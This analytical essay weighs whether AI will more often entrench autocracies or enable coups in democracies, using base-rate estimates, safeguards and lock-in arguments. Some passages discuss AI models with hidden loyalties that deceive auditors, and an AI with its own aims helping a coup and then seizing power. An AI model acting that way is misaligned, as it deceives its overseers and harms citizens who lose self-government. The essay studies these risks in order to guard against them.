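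Competition between AI companies protects a democracy better against a coup by the head of one company than against a self-coup by a president. If one company hides a loyalty in its models, its rivals have the skill and a commercial reason to expose it. But a president could buy systems from every company under contracts that require each system to follow his orders, and then having several suppliers would not help.

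Another objection is that armies are careful with new weapons and would be especially careful with machines that might turn on the government. Forethought replies that generals who fear losing a war will accept risks they would reject in peacetime, and that a warning about coups may seem speculative compared with an enemy's new drones. The war in Ukraine partly supports this, since both armies have adopted drones very quickly, but it doesn't show that an army would let machines act without human commanders. Today's military AI follows instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping its use legal.

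Military caution should therefore delay the danger, perhaps by many years, but not remove it. The delay is most useful if a country uses it to decide whom the machines will obey. If designers leave that decision until a war begins, they will probably have to accept whatever the head of state wants.

### Testing for hidden loyalties

Before buying a system, an army could have independent experts examine it for hidden aims. Asking it questions would not be enough, since a disloyal system would give the right answers. Forethought wants auditors to see the model's internals, its training data, the training code and the record of every change to that code. Anyone who had tampered with the model would then have to falsify several records and keep them consistent.

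Auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting, and the company may refuse to show them its most valuable secrets. If one company is far ahead, perhaps nobody else will understand its systems well enough to check them. Repeating an audit also helps less than it seems to, because a trick that deceives the first auditor will often deceive the others. Five audits that each had a 50% chance of finding a hidden loyalty would together have a 97% chance of finding it only if they were independent.

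However, even an unreliable audit can deter people. Executives at leading AI companies are already rich and powerful, so a 50% chance of prison would deter most of them. A president who controls the prosecutors has less to fear from an audit. He also needs hidden loyalties less, because he can ask for loyalty openly.

### Whether plotters could trust their own AI

A plotter who relies on AI systems must be sure that they will obey him during the coup. He can't rehearse it openly, and systems trained to follow the law might refuse or report him. An AI with its own aims might help him seize power, then remove him and take power for itself. Forethought thinks a plotter would be less likely to use a system whose aims were obviously wrong, but might unwittingly use one that hid them.

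Forethought also suggests that a head of state could ask his own advanced AI whether the military systems were loyal enough, but he would need some reason to trust that AI too. A plotter who thinks carefully would see this problem, and it probably makes a coup from within an AI company less likely, since a plotter there has no army to fall back on.

But people attempt coups without being sure of their supporters. Yoon went ahead although his defence minister had publicly doubted that the army would obey. A leader who expects to go to prison once he leaves office may accept a considerable risk that his AI systems will fail. Distrust of AI should therefore discourage plotters less when they are desperate.

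### Safeguards and their limits

Forethought proposes a range of safeguards, and most of them address one particular way of doing without accomplices.

| Safeguard | Danger it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems refuse illegal orders | AI staff loyal to one leader | The law may be unclear in a crisis |
| Several officials must approve major military orders | AI staff loyal to one leader | The leader may appoint those officials |
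| The army uses AI from several developers | Hidden loyalties | One developer may be far ahead of the rest |
| Independent auditors examine models and training records | Hidden loyalties | Companies may withhold access |
| Many people inside and outside government can use the strongest systems | Exclusive access | Some of those systems may be too dangerous to share |

A leader who already dominates the courts and the legislature could abolish many of these rules. Forethought argues that the rules would still help, because many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. Yoon's case only partly supports this. He tried to seize power without an easy opportunity, but he failed because the obstacles were still there.

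Safeguards work best if they are in place before anyone wants to remove them and if several institutions would have to agree to the removal. South Korea's rule that parliament can end martial law by a simple majority meets both conditions because it is in the constitution. A country that automates its army could likewise let its legislature halt the machines by a simple majority. The machines would then have to stop after such a vote even if their commander-in-chief ordered them to ignore it.

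## Estimating which outcome is likelier

As long as AI only assists human enforcers, the autocracies it keeps in power over the next ten years will probably outnumber the democracies it destroys, with perhaps three autocracies kept in power and one or two democracies destroyed. If machines replace soldiers and officials within that time, both numbers could be far larger, and the number of democracies destroyed could be the higher of the two.

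### What to count

The first number is how many of today's autocratic regimes will still be in power in ten years but would have fallen without AI. The second is how many of today's democracies will break down within ten years but would have survived without AI. A democracy that breaks down and then recovers still counts.

Both numbers depend on a comparison with a world without AI, which nobody can observe, so any estimate requires assumptions about how often such regimes would fall without AI and how much AI changes that rate. If a regime has a yearly chance h of falling, its chance of lasting ten years is (1 − h)^10. If AI multiplies the yearly chance by m, the chance of lasting ten years becomes (1 − mh)^10. The difference between the two, multiplied by the number of countries, is the expected number in which AI changes the outcome.

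### A worked example

Nord and colleagues count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies. If 4% of the autocracies fell each year, about 31 would fall in ten years. If AI halved that rate, only about 17 would fall, so AI would preserve about 14 autocracies. If 1% of the democracies broke down each year, about 8 would break down in ten years. If AI doubled that rate, about 16 would break down, so AI would add about 8 breakdowns.

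Those rates are only illustrative. The historical averages are about 5% for autocracies and 2% for democracies, and using them makes the two outcomes much closer in likelihood.

| Yearly rates before AI | Outcome | Falls without AI | Falls with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative | 92 autocracies at 4%, halved by AI | 31 | 17 | 14 preserved |
| Illustrative | 87 democracies at 1%, doubled by AI | 8 | 16 | 8 lost |
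| Historical | 92 autocracies at 5%, halved by AI | 37 | 21 | 16 preserved |
| Historical | 87 democracies at 2%, doubled by AI | 16 | 29 | 13 lost |

The break-even multiplier is how many times higher AI would have to make the failure rate of democracies for the number of democracies it destroys to equal the number of autocracies it preserves. The multiplier is 2.9 with the illustrative rates and 2.3 with the historical ones. If the true failure rate of today's autocracies is 4%, it falls to 2.1.

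Entrenchment looks likelier because autocracies have fallen more often than democracies. AI can preserve an autocracy only if it would otherwise have fallen, so AI could add very little if dictatorships already almost never fell.

### Which input matters most

The next table shows how the estimates change when one input changes at a time. The starting case assumes that AI halves the historical rate at which autocracies end and doubles the historical rate at which democracies fall. Each result lists the autocracies preserved, then the democracies lost.

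| Input | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracies' yearly rate | 3% | 11 and 13 | 5% | 16 and 13 |
| Democracies' yearly rate | 1% | 16 and 8 | 2.5% | 16 and 15 |
| AI's cut to the autocracies' rate | A tenth | 3 and 13 | Four-fifths | 28 and 13 |
| AI's increase to the democracies' rate | A tenth | 16 and 1 | Fivefold | 16 and 41 |

The answer depends most on AI's effect on democracies, which is also the input with the least evidence. The range in the table is wide because nobody has measured this effect.

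The past rates matter less, but they are uncertain too, partly because experts disagree about what counts as a breakdown. Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, found 40 democratic breakdowns between 2000 and 2018 by V-Dem's definition but only 22 by that of Polity, another long-running dataset. Those counts give annual rates of a little over 2% and a little over 1%. For anyone who prefers Polity's stricter count, the rate is therefore close to the illustrative 1%, which favours entrenchment.

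If AI's effects are small and the historical rates otherwise hold, then over ten years each 1% cut in the rate at which autocratic regimes fall would preserve about 0.3 of a regime, and each 1% increase in the rate at which democracies fall would destroy about 0.15 of a democracy. AI would therefore have to raise the democracies' rate by about twice the percentage by which it cuts the autocracies' rate to destroy as many democracies as it preserves autocracies.

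A fair guess is that today's AI cuts the rate at which autocracies fall by about a tenth. Facial recognition reduced one kind of unrest in China by a quarter. Crowds and public pressure have removed only about a fifth of dictators, so a similar reduction in unrest elsewhere would cut the rate by about 5%. Watching officers and officials might cut it by another 5%. The guess for democracies, that AI raises the rate at which they fall by a tenth, is little more than a placeholder. Together these guesses imply that AI would preserve three autocracies and end between one and two democracies.

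### Mistakes that change the count

The easiest mistake is to credit AI with the survival of regimes that would have lasted without it. If AI cuts the rate at which autocracies fall by a tenth, about 58 of the 92 regimes will still be in power after ten years, and nearly all of them will have used AI in some form. But 55 would have survived anyway, so crediting AI with all 58 would overstate its effect almost twentyfold.

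Assuming that AI affects every regime equally is also a mistake. Suppose that 20 of the autocracies are fragile and fall at 13% a year, while the other 72 fall at 2.8%, which keeps the average at 5%. Halving every rate then preserves 14 regimes over ten years, compared with 16 if all 92 fell at 5%. If only the 72 stable regimes have the money and organisation to use AI well, the number preserved drops to 8. The assumption distorts the estimate more for democracies, because the countries with the best AI are mostly rich, old democracies that hardly ever break down. Doubling a rate of 0.1% a year in 20 such countries adds only 0.2 expected breakdowns over ten years.

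Estimates also go wrong when they ignore AI's help to a ruler's opponents. Protesters can use AI to organise and to get round censorship, and a security chief can use it to plan a palace coup. If surveillance cuts the rate at which autocracies fall by 20% and help to opponents raises it by 10%, the net cut is 12%, and AI preserves fewer than four regimes instead of six. In democracies, journalists, courts and opposition parties can use AI too, so on balance it could even make breakdown less likely there.

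### How the wording changes the answer

"Likelier" could mean several things. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for entrenchment and the second for seizure.

| Question | AI changes each rate by a tenth | AI halves one rate and doubles the other |
|---|---|---|
| How many countries? | 3 and 1.4 | 16 and 13 |
| How many people live in them? | 190 million and 36 million | 1.1 billion and 330 million |
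| What is the chance of at least one case? | 95% and 77% | Almost 100% for both |
| How many countries lack a democracy they would have had? | 1.9 and 1.4 | 10 and 13 |
| What is the chance in a country leading in AI? | 1.3% in China and 0.5% in the United States | 7% in China and 5% in the United States |

Entrenchment has its largest lead when outcomes are compared by the number of people affected, because the average autocracy has 65 million inhabitants and the average democracy has 25 million. AI would have to multiply the rate of seizures in democracies by about five for them to affect as many people. These estimates are averages over possible futures. Because China and India hold nearly half of the people who live in autocracies, the number affected by entrenchment will be far below the average of 1.1 billion in most futures and far above it in a few. Counting India as a democracy narrows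 the gap to about 0.8 billion people for entrenchment and 0.5 billion for new seizures.

The chance of at least one case is a poor way to compare the outcomes, because at least one case of each is likely even if AI has a small effect. A single example of either is therefore weak evidence of which is more common.

The fourth question matters because fewer than half of the fallen autocracies that Geddes and colleagues studied became democracies. If AI halves the rate at which autocracies fall and doubles the rate at which democracies are overthrown, it will end more democracies than it prevents.

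The last row uses yearly rates for China and the United States, and neither rate is well known. Party regimes have fallen at about 3% a year, but China's has lasted since 1949, so the table uses 1.5%. For the United States it uses 0.5%, much higher than most historical models would give. Treisman estimated a yearly risk of 0.04% with Polity's definition of breakdown and 0.07% with V-Dem's. Leaving aside foreign occupations, he found that no democracy had failed after lasting more than 52 years, or with an income per person above about $26,000, which is less than half the American level.

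Treisman's data end before the sharp fall in America's V-Dem score in 2025, and Polity itself stopped counting the country as a democracy in 2020, which he thinks broke Polity's own rules. He repeated his conclusion in *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023). His estimates are still a good reason not to compare the United States with Germany in 1932, which was 115 times likelier to lose its democracy in his model. The rates are so uncertain that the chances for China and the United States are too close to rank.

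### Published forecasts and surveys

Nobody appears to have published a forecast of either number as defined here. The closest is an estimate that Forethought's Tom Davidson gave in July 2025 in the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*. According to the transcript in Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson guessed that the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years was "10% or something", compared with around 2% from existing political trends without AI. He said he was thinking of the United States. When the host asked about five years, he said there was a risk but gave no number.

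Spread evenly over 30 years, Davidson's figures imply a yearly risk in the United States of 0.35% with AI and 0.07% without it. The second figure matches Treisman's estimate from V-Dem data. AI therefore raises the risk about fivefold, well above the break-even multipliers, but from such a low rate that it adds less than three percentage points over ten years. Davidson would probably put more of the risk in the years after AI can do its own research.

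Other forecasts concern democracy after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *Five years after AGI, how much democracy will there be?* (will_aldred, 2024) received a median answer of 13% from 36 forecasters. The title does not define the measure, so the figure is easy to misuse. 13% would be almost double the share of people who live in liberal democracies today (7%), but half the share who live in either liberal or electoral democracies (26%). The same user asked *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?*, and 59 forecasters gave a 6% chance. This is not an estimate of how likely a company is to seize power, though military power would make a seizure easier.

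80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, has covered both subjects. Its overview *Stable totalitarianism* uses a "highly simplified calculation" to put the chance of a totalitarian regime that lasts indefinitely below 1%. That is a much more extreme outcome than a dictator surviving ten extra years. *Extreme power concentration* gives no number but calls the probability "high enough to be very concerning".

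*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a 2023 survey of AI researchers, covers entrenchment more directly. According to *Researchers Weigh in on AI Concerns*, from America's New Majority Project, 73% of the researchers surveyed were substantially or extremely concerned about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. The question measures concern, not probability, and a researcher could be extremely concerned about an outcome with a 5% chance of happening.

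Prediction markets and forecasting sites also cover coups and democracy without asking about AI:

- In mid-2025, Manifold's *Which of these nations will experience a successful coup d'etat before 2040?* gave Iran a 43% chance and Russia 41%. Each implies a little under 4% a year. Manifold's traders bet play money.
- Manifold's *Will elements of the Trump administration attempt a coup* gave a 38% chance of an attempt by January 2029. It had only 15 traders, and a failed attempt would count.
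- Metaculus' *What fraction of the world's population will live in a democracy* (2021) had a forecast of 52.5% for 2040. That is twice V-Dem's current figure, so the forecasters either expected great progress or had a looser definition in mind.
- Metaculus also combines 153 questions about American democracy into a single index. As Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* reports, the level expected for 2027–28 peaked at 47% in late 2025 and then fell to 39%. Neither figure is the chance that American democracy will end.

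Long-term prediction markets are a poor source of probabilities for rare events. The forum post *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US* explains that a trader who sees a 1% risk priced at 5% must tie up 95 cents for years to win 5 cents. Few bother, so the price stays too high. Readers can also mistake the odds that a ruler will leave for the odds that his regime will fall. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* mentions a market that gave a 20% chance of Ali Khamenei being out by the end of the month. His regime remained in power after he was gone.

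Forecasters could usefully compare pairs of similar countries, predicting, for example, whether autocracies that automate their police will fall less often than those that don't. Even these forecasts would cover only the kind of AI that governments already have.

### If machines replace soldiers and officials

Every regime in the historical data needed people to obey it, so past rates are weak evidence about rulers who do not need human obedience. 80,000 Hours argues that even a ruler's death might matter less if AI systems kept running the state according to his wishes.

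If this second stage lasted all ten years and cut the autocracies' rate by four-fifths, AI would preserve 28 regimes and the break-even multiplier would rise to 3.4. Even perfect protection could preserve only 37, because the other 55 would have survived anyway. The ceiling for seizures is much higher, because all 71 democracies that would otherwise survive could in principle fall.

The number of democracies that would fall depends on whether AI multiplies existing dangers or adds a new one. If Davidson's fivefold increase applied to every democracy, the average rate would rise from 2% to 10% and AI would destroy 41 democracies. But his figures can also be read as an extra risk of 0.28 percentage points a year. If that were added to the rate in every democracy, AI would destroy only two. We can't tell from history which reading is right. Multiplying seems to fit a president who automates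 the work of officials, because that speeds up a familiar kind of takeover, while adding seems to fit a company head with a secretly loyal army, because that would be a new danger.

Cases could also stop being independent of each other. Davidson imagines the United States selling India AI systems that are secretly loyal to American interests. If one supplier did this to many countries, their governments could all fall at once. An average of 13 lost democracies might then mean a 15% chance of losing all 87 and an 85% chance of losing none.

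The second stage may also arrive late in the decade or not at all. If it lasted only for the final three years, and effects stayed as small as today's until then, the estimates would fall from 28 preserved autocracies to about 10 and from 41 lost democracies to about 17. 80,000 Hours lists several reasons power might stay dispersed, including limits on what AI can do and effective regulation.

There is perhaps a 70% chance that AI will preserve more autocracies than it destroys democracies over the next ten years. Autocrats can automate their armies and police openly, whereas a seizure of power requires someone willing to risk prison and a state that has already automated enough of its work. Most of the remaining 30% covers futures in which elected leaders gain control of automated forces before parliaments and courts have decided whose orders those forces must follow.

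## Weighing the harm of democratization that never comes

When AI keeps an autocracy in power, some people who would have become free do not. If today's AI makes autocracies fall a tenth less often, about two countries that would have become democracies over the next ten years will remain autocracies. If they have the average population of an autocracy and would have stayed democratic for 20 years, the loss is about 2.5 billion person-years of political freedom (each is one person living in a democracy for one year). AI that enforced a ruler's wishes after his death could cause a far greater loss, but very few autocrats could build it.

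### A loss without a date

When soldiers overthrow an elected president, the news is out within hours, and the victims know what they have lost. The harm is harder to see when AI helps an autocrat survive a crisis that would otherwise have brought him down, because the only visible result is that he stays in office.

The loss is hard to see even in statistics. If two countries that would have democratized within ten years do not, about 19 autocracies will become democracies in that time instead of 21. Such a total typically varies by about four in either direction by chance, so nobody would notice that two were missing, let alone know which ones.

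People also tend to judge a country by whether it is getting worse, so they can overlook the harm done by an autocrat who keeps it from becoming freer. Denying a Belarusian a fair election harms her even if she has never voted in one and is no less free than last year, just as a company that keeps a working drug off the market harms the patients it would have cured, even though they are no sicker than before. Losing freedom may still be worse than never gaining it, since a journalist in a new dictatorship can go to prison for articles that were legal when she wrote them. Apart from such added harms, a year without freedom is the same loss to people who once had it and people who never did.

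### Which ways out AI could close

Autocracies have become democracies after splits in the ruling elite, mass protests, pressure from workers and defeats in war, often in combination. In Burkina Faso, allies of President Blaise Compaoré began to leave him in 2010, and one of them founded what became the largest opposition party in parliament. Soldiers mutinied in 2011. When mass protests broke out against Compaoré in 2014, he resigned after 27 years in power.

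*After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) compares how long-serving autocrats, excluding monarchs, have left office since the Cold War. Those who died in office had elites who agreed on using repression, while those forced out had usually lost senior allies first. Protests removed 24% of the rulers who had lasted at least 20 years, and coups removed 10%. Technology that stops protests is therefore more useful to a ruler like Putin than to a new dictator, whose colleagues are the main threat to him.

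Workers and soldiers have also won political rights because rulers needed them. Von Knebel reviews research suggesting that European governments extended the vote around major wars because they needed large armies, and that industrial economies gave educated workers more bargaining power. In Poland, strikes that began in the Gdańsk shipyard in 1980 led to a union, Solidarity, which the Communist government banned but eventually had to negotiate with. Surveillance can help a government find the organisers of such a strike, but the government still needs workers to build ships. If AI and robots could build them instead, workers would lose the leverage they get from withholding their labour.

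Defeat in war can discredit a regime that has kept its opponents at home under control. Argentina's generals lost the Falklands War in 1982, and the country elected a civilian president the next year. AI would close this path to democracy only if it helped the autocrat win wars or deterred others from fighting him. If his enemies had better AI, he would be more vulnerable to defeat than before.

| Way out | AI that helps human enforcers | AI that replaces soldiers and workers |
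|---|---|---|
| Split in the ruling elite | Partly closes it, by exposing some plotters | Largely closes it if the ruler alone controls the machines |
| Mass protest | Partly closes it, mostly against known organisers | Largely closes it |
| Bargaining by workers and soldiers | Hardly affects it | Closes it |
| Defeat in war | Hardly affects it | Depends on who has the better AI |
| The ruler's death | Does not affect it directly | Could close it if machines enforce his choice of heir or his policies |

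### Death and succession

Death has been the only certain end to a dictator's rule, but it seldom ends his regime. Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* covers all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. A year later, 87% of their regimes were still in power, compared with 43% when leaders left office in other ways. Of the regimes that collapsed after a death, 30% gave way to democracy, compared with 46% of those that collapsed after other exits.

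Multiplying these figures gives about a 4% chance of democracy within a year of a natural death and a 26% chance after any other exit. The first figure is based on very few cases, since 13% of 79 is about ten collapsed regimes, and only about three of those became democracies. The gap also partly reflects circumstances, because autocrats who lose office by force often govern countries already in turmoil.

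Assassinations provide a better test of how much the ruler himself matters. Whether a bullet kills or misses is largely luck, so countries where an attempt succeeded should otherwise resemble those where it failed. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared the two groups, and NBER's *Do Assassinations Change History?* (2008) reports that a move towards democracy in the following year was 13 percentage points more likely if the autocrat died than if he survived. So a ruler's sudden removal can lead to democratization, even though an expected death rarely does.

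This gives AI an indirect effect on succession. Suppose AI surveillance prevents an uprising that would have toppled a 70-year-old president, and he dies of natural causes in office at 85. Uprisings that topple a leader often lead to democracy, while a leader's natural death in office almost never does, so the surveillance made democratization less likely without lengthening his life.

Choosing an heir is dangerous for a dictator because the heir may take control before the dictator is ready to give it up. In Kazakhstan, Nursultan Nazarbayev handed the presidency to Kassym-Jomart Tokayev in 2019 and kept control from behind the scenes. When protests broke out in January 2022, Tokayev forced him out of his remaining post and arrested his intelligence chief. Most autocrats avoid naming a successor for this reason, according to Kendall-Taylor and Frantz.

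An automated army could make it safer for a ruler to name a successor. He could have it obey him until doctors certified his death, and obey his son from then on. This would keep the son from using the army to take over early and rivals from using it to stop him afterwards. It would also make the doctors among the most powerful people in the country, since they would decide when control of the army passed to the son.

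Older methods of managing succession already work most of the time, as they did in Iran's quick wartime succession. AI has more to offer a personal dictator who has weakened every institution that could choose his successor. Good Authority reports that 22% of highly personalised regimes collapsed when the leader died, compared with 6% of those with a strong party or other established institutions. If AI closed that gap, personal dictatorships would survive a leader's death more often, but only as often as regimes with strong institutions already do without AI.

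### Aims that outlive the ruler

A more extreme possibility is lock-in, a state of affairs so stable that later generations cannot change it. The economist Bryan Caplan described one version in *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophes. In extracts published by Econlib (2005), he observes that the worst regimes softened when new leaders took over. Killing in the Soviet Union fell greatly after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives after Mao. To last, a totalitarian regime must therefore produce successors who still believe in it.

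Caplan thinks free countries make it hard for totalitarian states to last. If a totalitarian state lets its future leaders learn from the outside world, they may lose faith in the system. If it isolates them, it falls behind its rivals. He concludes that the main dangers are technology that solves the problem of succession and a world government that leaves no free country to compare with. According to Econlib (2008), he gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand.

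Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) how AI could remove the need for loyal successors. The ruler's aims would first have to be stored in a form that machines could apply, such as a detailed set of instructions, an AI trained on his decisions or, much more speculatively, a working digital copy of his brain. AI systems in the army and administration would then carry out these aims, consulting the stored version when something new came up. They would also check each other and replace any system that had drifted from the ruler's aims.

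Computers can preserve information far more reliably than people can pass their convictions on to their children. Suppose a machine keeps three copies of each digit of the instructions and regularly corrects any copy that differs from the other two. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong between checks, the chance that at least two do is about three in a million. Keeping more copies, in different countries, would lower it further.

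Halving a regime's risk of falling would come nowhere near lock-in, as the table shows.

| Yearly risk of falling | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, the historical rate for monarchies | 13% | Almost zero |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

Confident claims about long-lived dictators assume a very low annual risk of losing power. In introducing its interview with the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, the 80,000 Hours podcast reports Caplan's view that Stalin would have an 80% chance of still ruling Russia today if he had never aged. Over some 70 years, that implies a risk of about 0.3% a year. Even monarchies have fallen at a far higher rate, so the base rates support Sandberg, who disagreed with Caplan.

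The risk is low enough for lock-in only if several assumptions hold at once. The engineers must succeed in giving AI systems the ruler's aims, because error correction also preserves any mistake in the original. For example, a ruler might tell his machines to keep order without saying what to do if his own family started a civil war. The regime must also have no rival strong enough to destroy it. Finnveden and colleagues mostly consider an institution backed by the world's leading economic and military powers, which could defend itself against everyone else. Finally, the regime must survive natural disasters, perhaps by keeping spare factories and copies of its systems in many places.

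The assumption about rivals rules out most of today's autocrats, including those in Russia and the Gulf, who can't count on a steady supply of advanced chips. China is the obvious candidate among today's autocracies, but even its government would have to hold off other powers for centuries. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* points out that no totalitarian state has come close to such dominance.

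Holden Karnofsky's case for the importance of this century depends partly on lock-in, but he lists lock-in among the weakest points of his argument in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*. He calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Lock-in is a serious possibility for whoever leads the world in AI, but it doesn't describe well what happens when a typical dictator buys AI.

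### What democratization does for income, health and killing

*Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known estimate of the economic gain. It followed countries from 1960 to 2010 and found that becoming a democracy raised income per person by about 20% in the long run. The main difficulty is that dictatorships tend to fall during recessions, so new democracies often start out poor and then grow simply because the recession ends. The study therefore compared countries with similar recent growth, only some of which became democracies. Another test used waves of democratization in neighbouring countries, which can spread across a border for reasons unrelated to the local economy, and produced similar results.

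The economic gain from democratization comes slowly. Acemoglu told MIT News that new democracies are not appreciably richer after five or six years, and that the gain takes about 25 years to reach 20%. That averages about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year.

Other economists doubt that there is any gain. For *Democracy Does Not Cause Growth*, Ruiz Pozuelo, Slipowitz and Vuletin (2016) surveyed 165 country experts to find out which transitions had resulted from economic trouble and which had other causes. They report no gain after transitions with other causes, which should give the cleaner test. Their method depends on experts' memories of why a regime fell, so the result doesn't refute the 20% estimate, but any estimate from zero to 20% is defensible.

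The evidence on child deaths is also divided. Masayuki Kudamatsu (2012) used birth histories from surveys in 28 African countries to compare babies born to the same mother before and after democratization, so healthier or richer women having more of the children can't explain the result. Infant deaths fell by 12 per 1,000 births, which was 12% of the average rate. But Michael Ross, in *Is Democracy Good for the Poor?* (2006), found little or no effect worldwide once he included autocracies with good health records that earlier studies had left out. Kudamatsu's comparison is more convincing, but it covers only sub-Saharan Africa after the Cold War, where many deaths were easily preventable. The effect in Russia or Saudi Arabia would be much smaller, because few babies die there.

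How much governments kill their own people depends more on the type of regime. Barbara Harff (2003) studied 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997, of which 35 led to genocide or the mass killing of political opponents. Such killing was about three and a half times as likely under autocracies as under democracies, after allowing for other causes. She compared different countries in crisis, so her result does not prove that democratizing an autocracy would cut the danger by the same factor. Davenport and Armstrong (2004) found that small steps towards democracy did little to reduce torture and political killing, which fell only in countries that were already fairly democratic.

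### An example in person-years

Russia has about 144 million people. According to Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, personal rulers who reach both age 65 and 20 years in power rule for an average of 36 years in total, which would take Putin to about the start of 2036. Democracy followed the exit of such rulers in 8% of cases. If a Russian democracy lasted 20 years, it would provide 2.88 billion person-years of democracy, so an 8% chance of it amounts to about 230 million expected person-years.

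If AI removed this chance entirely, Russians would therefore lose 230 million expected person-years of freedom. If AI reduced the chance by a tenth, they would lose 23 million, equivalent to 20 years of democracy for a city of 1.15 million people. Democracy followed 20% of personal rulers of any age who lasted at least 20 years, and using that rate would raise the two figures to 580 million and 58 million.

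This calculation gives Russia only one opportunity to democratize. Putin's successor would be newly in power, and democracy has followed 48% of the autocrats who left within 20 years. If the successor had a 50% chance of leaving that early, the total chance of democracy would rise from 8% to about 30%, worth some 870 million person-years. That is probably too optimistic, because countries whose rulers fall quickly tend to have stronger opposition parties and courts than Putin will leave behind. But it shows why protecting his successor could do more harm than protecting Putin.

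Lock-in could outweigh all of these figures even if it is very unlikely. Suppose that Russia would otherwise be a democracy for half of the next 1,000 years. A 1% chance of losing all of that would be an expected loss of 720 million person-years of democracy, and a 0.1% chance would be an expected loss of 72 million. Nobody can tell whether the chance of lock-in is 1% or 0.1%, so the harm of ordinary entrenchment is a sounder basis for a judgement.

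### What might make the loss smaller

Fewer than half of the autocracies that fell became democracies, and the share was much lower for monarchies. The Russian example already allows for this, but a change from one autocracy to another also matters. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz find that repression tends to ease in the five years after an autocrat leaves, most of all after long personal rule. AI that keeps such a ruler in office can therefore harm people who had no prospect of democracy.

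The next regime can also be far worse. In 1975 the Khmer Rouge overthrew a military-backed government in Cambodia and killed about a quarter of the population within four years. Disasters on that scale are rare, but they are a good reason not to count every autocrat's survival as a loss.

AI might also make people under autocracy richer. If it doubled incomes, Russians under a dictator would be far richer than a 20% gain from democracy would make them today. But a democratic Russia would have AI too, so the fair comparison is between two rich countries, only one of which lets people vote out the government. A ruler who no longer needed his subjects' work could still choose to share the wealth, as Gulf rulers do now, but his subjects would have no way to make him do so.

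A secure ruler would plausibly use less violence, since a king who knows that nobody can overthrow him has little reason to shoot demonstrators. But autocrats who ruled for decades became more repressive towards the end, and the increase was greatest among those who died in office, according to Kendall-Taylor and Frantz. These rulers may have survived because they used more force, or they may never have felt as safe as they look in hindsight.

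Caplan's account of totalitarianism gives another reason for doubt. He argues that the regimes that killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century needed only a small part of that brutality to stay in power, and used most of it to try to turn ordinary people into willing servants of the state. A ruler with that aim would not stop killing because he felt secure, and he could pursue it with less fear of resistance. Most autocrats have more modest aims and might well become gentler. Their subjects would be physically safer but no closer to choosing their own government, and the ruler would have less reason than ever to let them.

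## Weighing the harm of a seizure in a leading AI country

A seizure of power in the United States would probably do more harm than entrenchment in any single autocracy, except perhaps China. About 340 million people would lose their democracy, and the new ruler would control the world's strongest AI and might use it to dominate other states. But AI is much more likely to entrench existing autocrats than to bring about an American seizure, so the seizure does more expected harm only if it has a good chance of leading to worldwide rule that lasts for centuries.

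Forethought argues in *AI-Enabled Coups* that very rapid AI development could give one country extreme dominance over all others, so whoever seized power there could end up in effective control of the world. They could then replace even their closest allies with AI, leaving nobody to restrain them. Forethought's forum post introducing the paper suggests that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to stage a coup in the United States first. 80,000 Hours shares the worry but points out that no institution today, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions. Someone who seized power in Washington would still be far from controlling the world.

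### How one country could outgrow the rest

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, describes how one country could dominate others without a war. When economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes stay the same. Davidson expects growth to speed up once AI and robots can do mental and physical work, because a country can then turn its output into more workers, who produce more output. In his simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Its output after t years is Y/(1 − cYt), where Y is its starting output and c is the same constant for every country.

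Suppose the leading country starts with 60% of world output and grows at 6% a year, while everyone else together has 40% and grows at 4%, and that both growth rates rise as the economies get larger. The leader's share reaches 69% after 10 years, 86% after 15 and 98% after 16.5. By then its economy doubles in a month. So a moderate lead becomes dominance only if growth reaches rates that no economy has come close to, and Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

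The leader also needs to start with more than half of world output, because the other countries can trade with each other and grow as one bloc. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson thinks AI could raise its share above half, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. American output is now about a third of the rest of the world's, and if AI multiplied that ratio by eight, the American share of world output would be 73%. But Britain's rise took generations, and other countries then copied its machines.

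Davidson finds it the most convincing objection to his argument that other countries could copy American technology. The Chinese firm DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. Most of the world's factories are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by helping, say, German workers build new machines in Germany. To prevent that, the American government would have to block its own companies' sales. Ending trade suddenly would also be expensive, because no country can make advanced chips alone. In Davidson's illustration, output everywhere temporarily falls to a third of its previous level.

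An elected government would probably not do this, because companies would fight to keep their sales and many voters would object to shutting out friendly democracies. A usurper whose AI systems ran the government and much of the economy could forbid the trade. Davidson's argument is therefore stronger for a country that has suffered a coup than for the United States as it is now.

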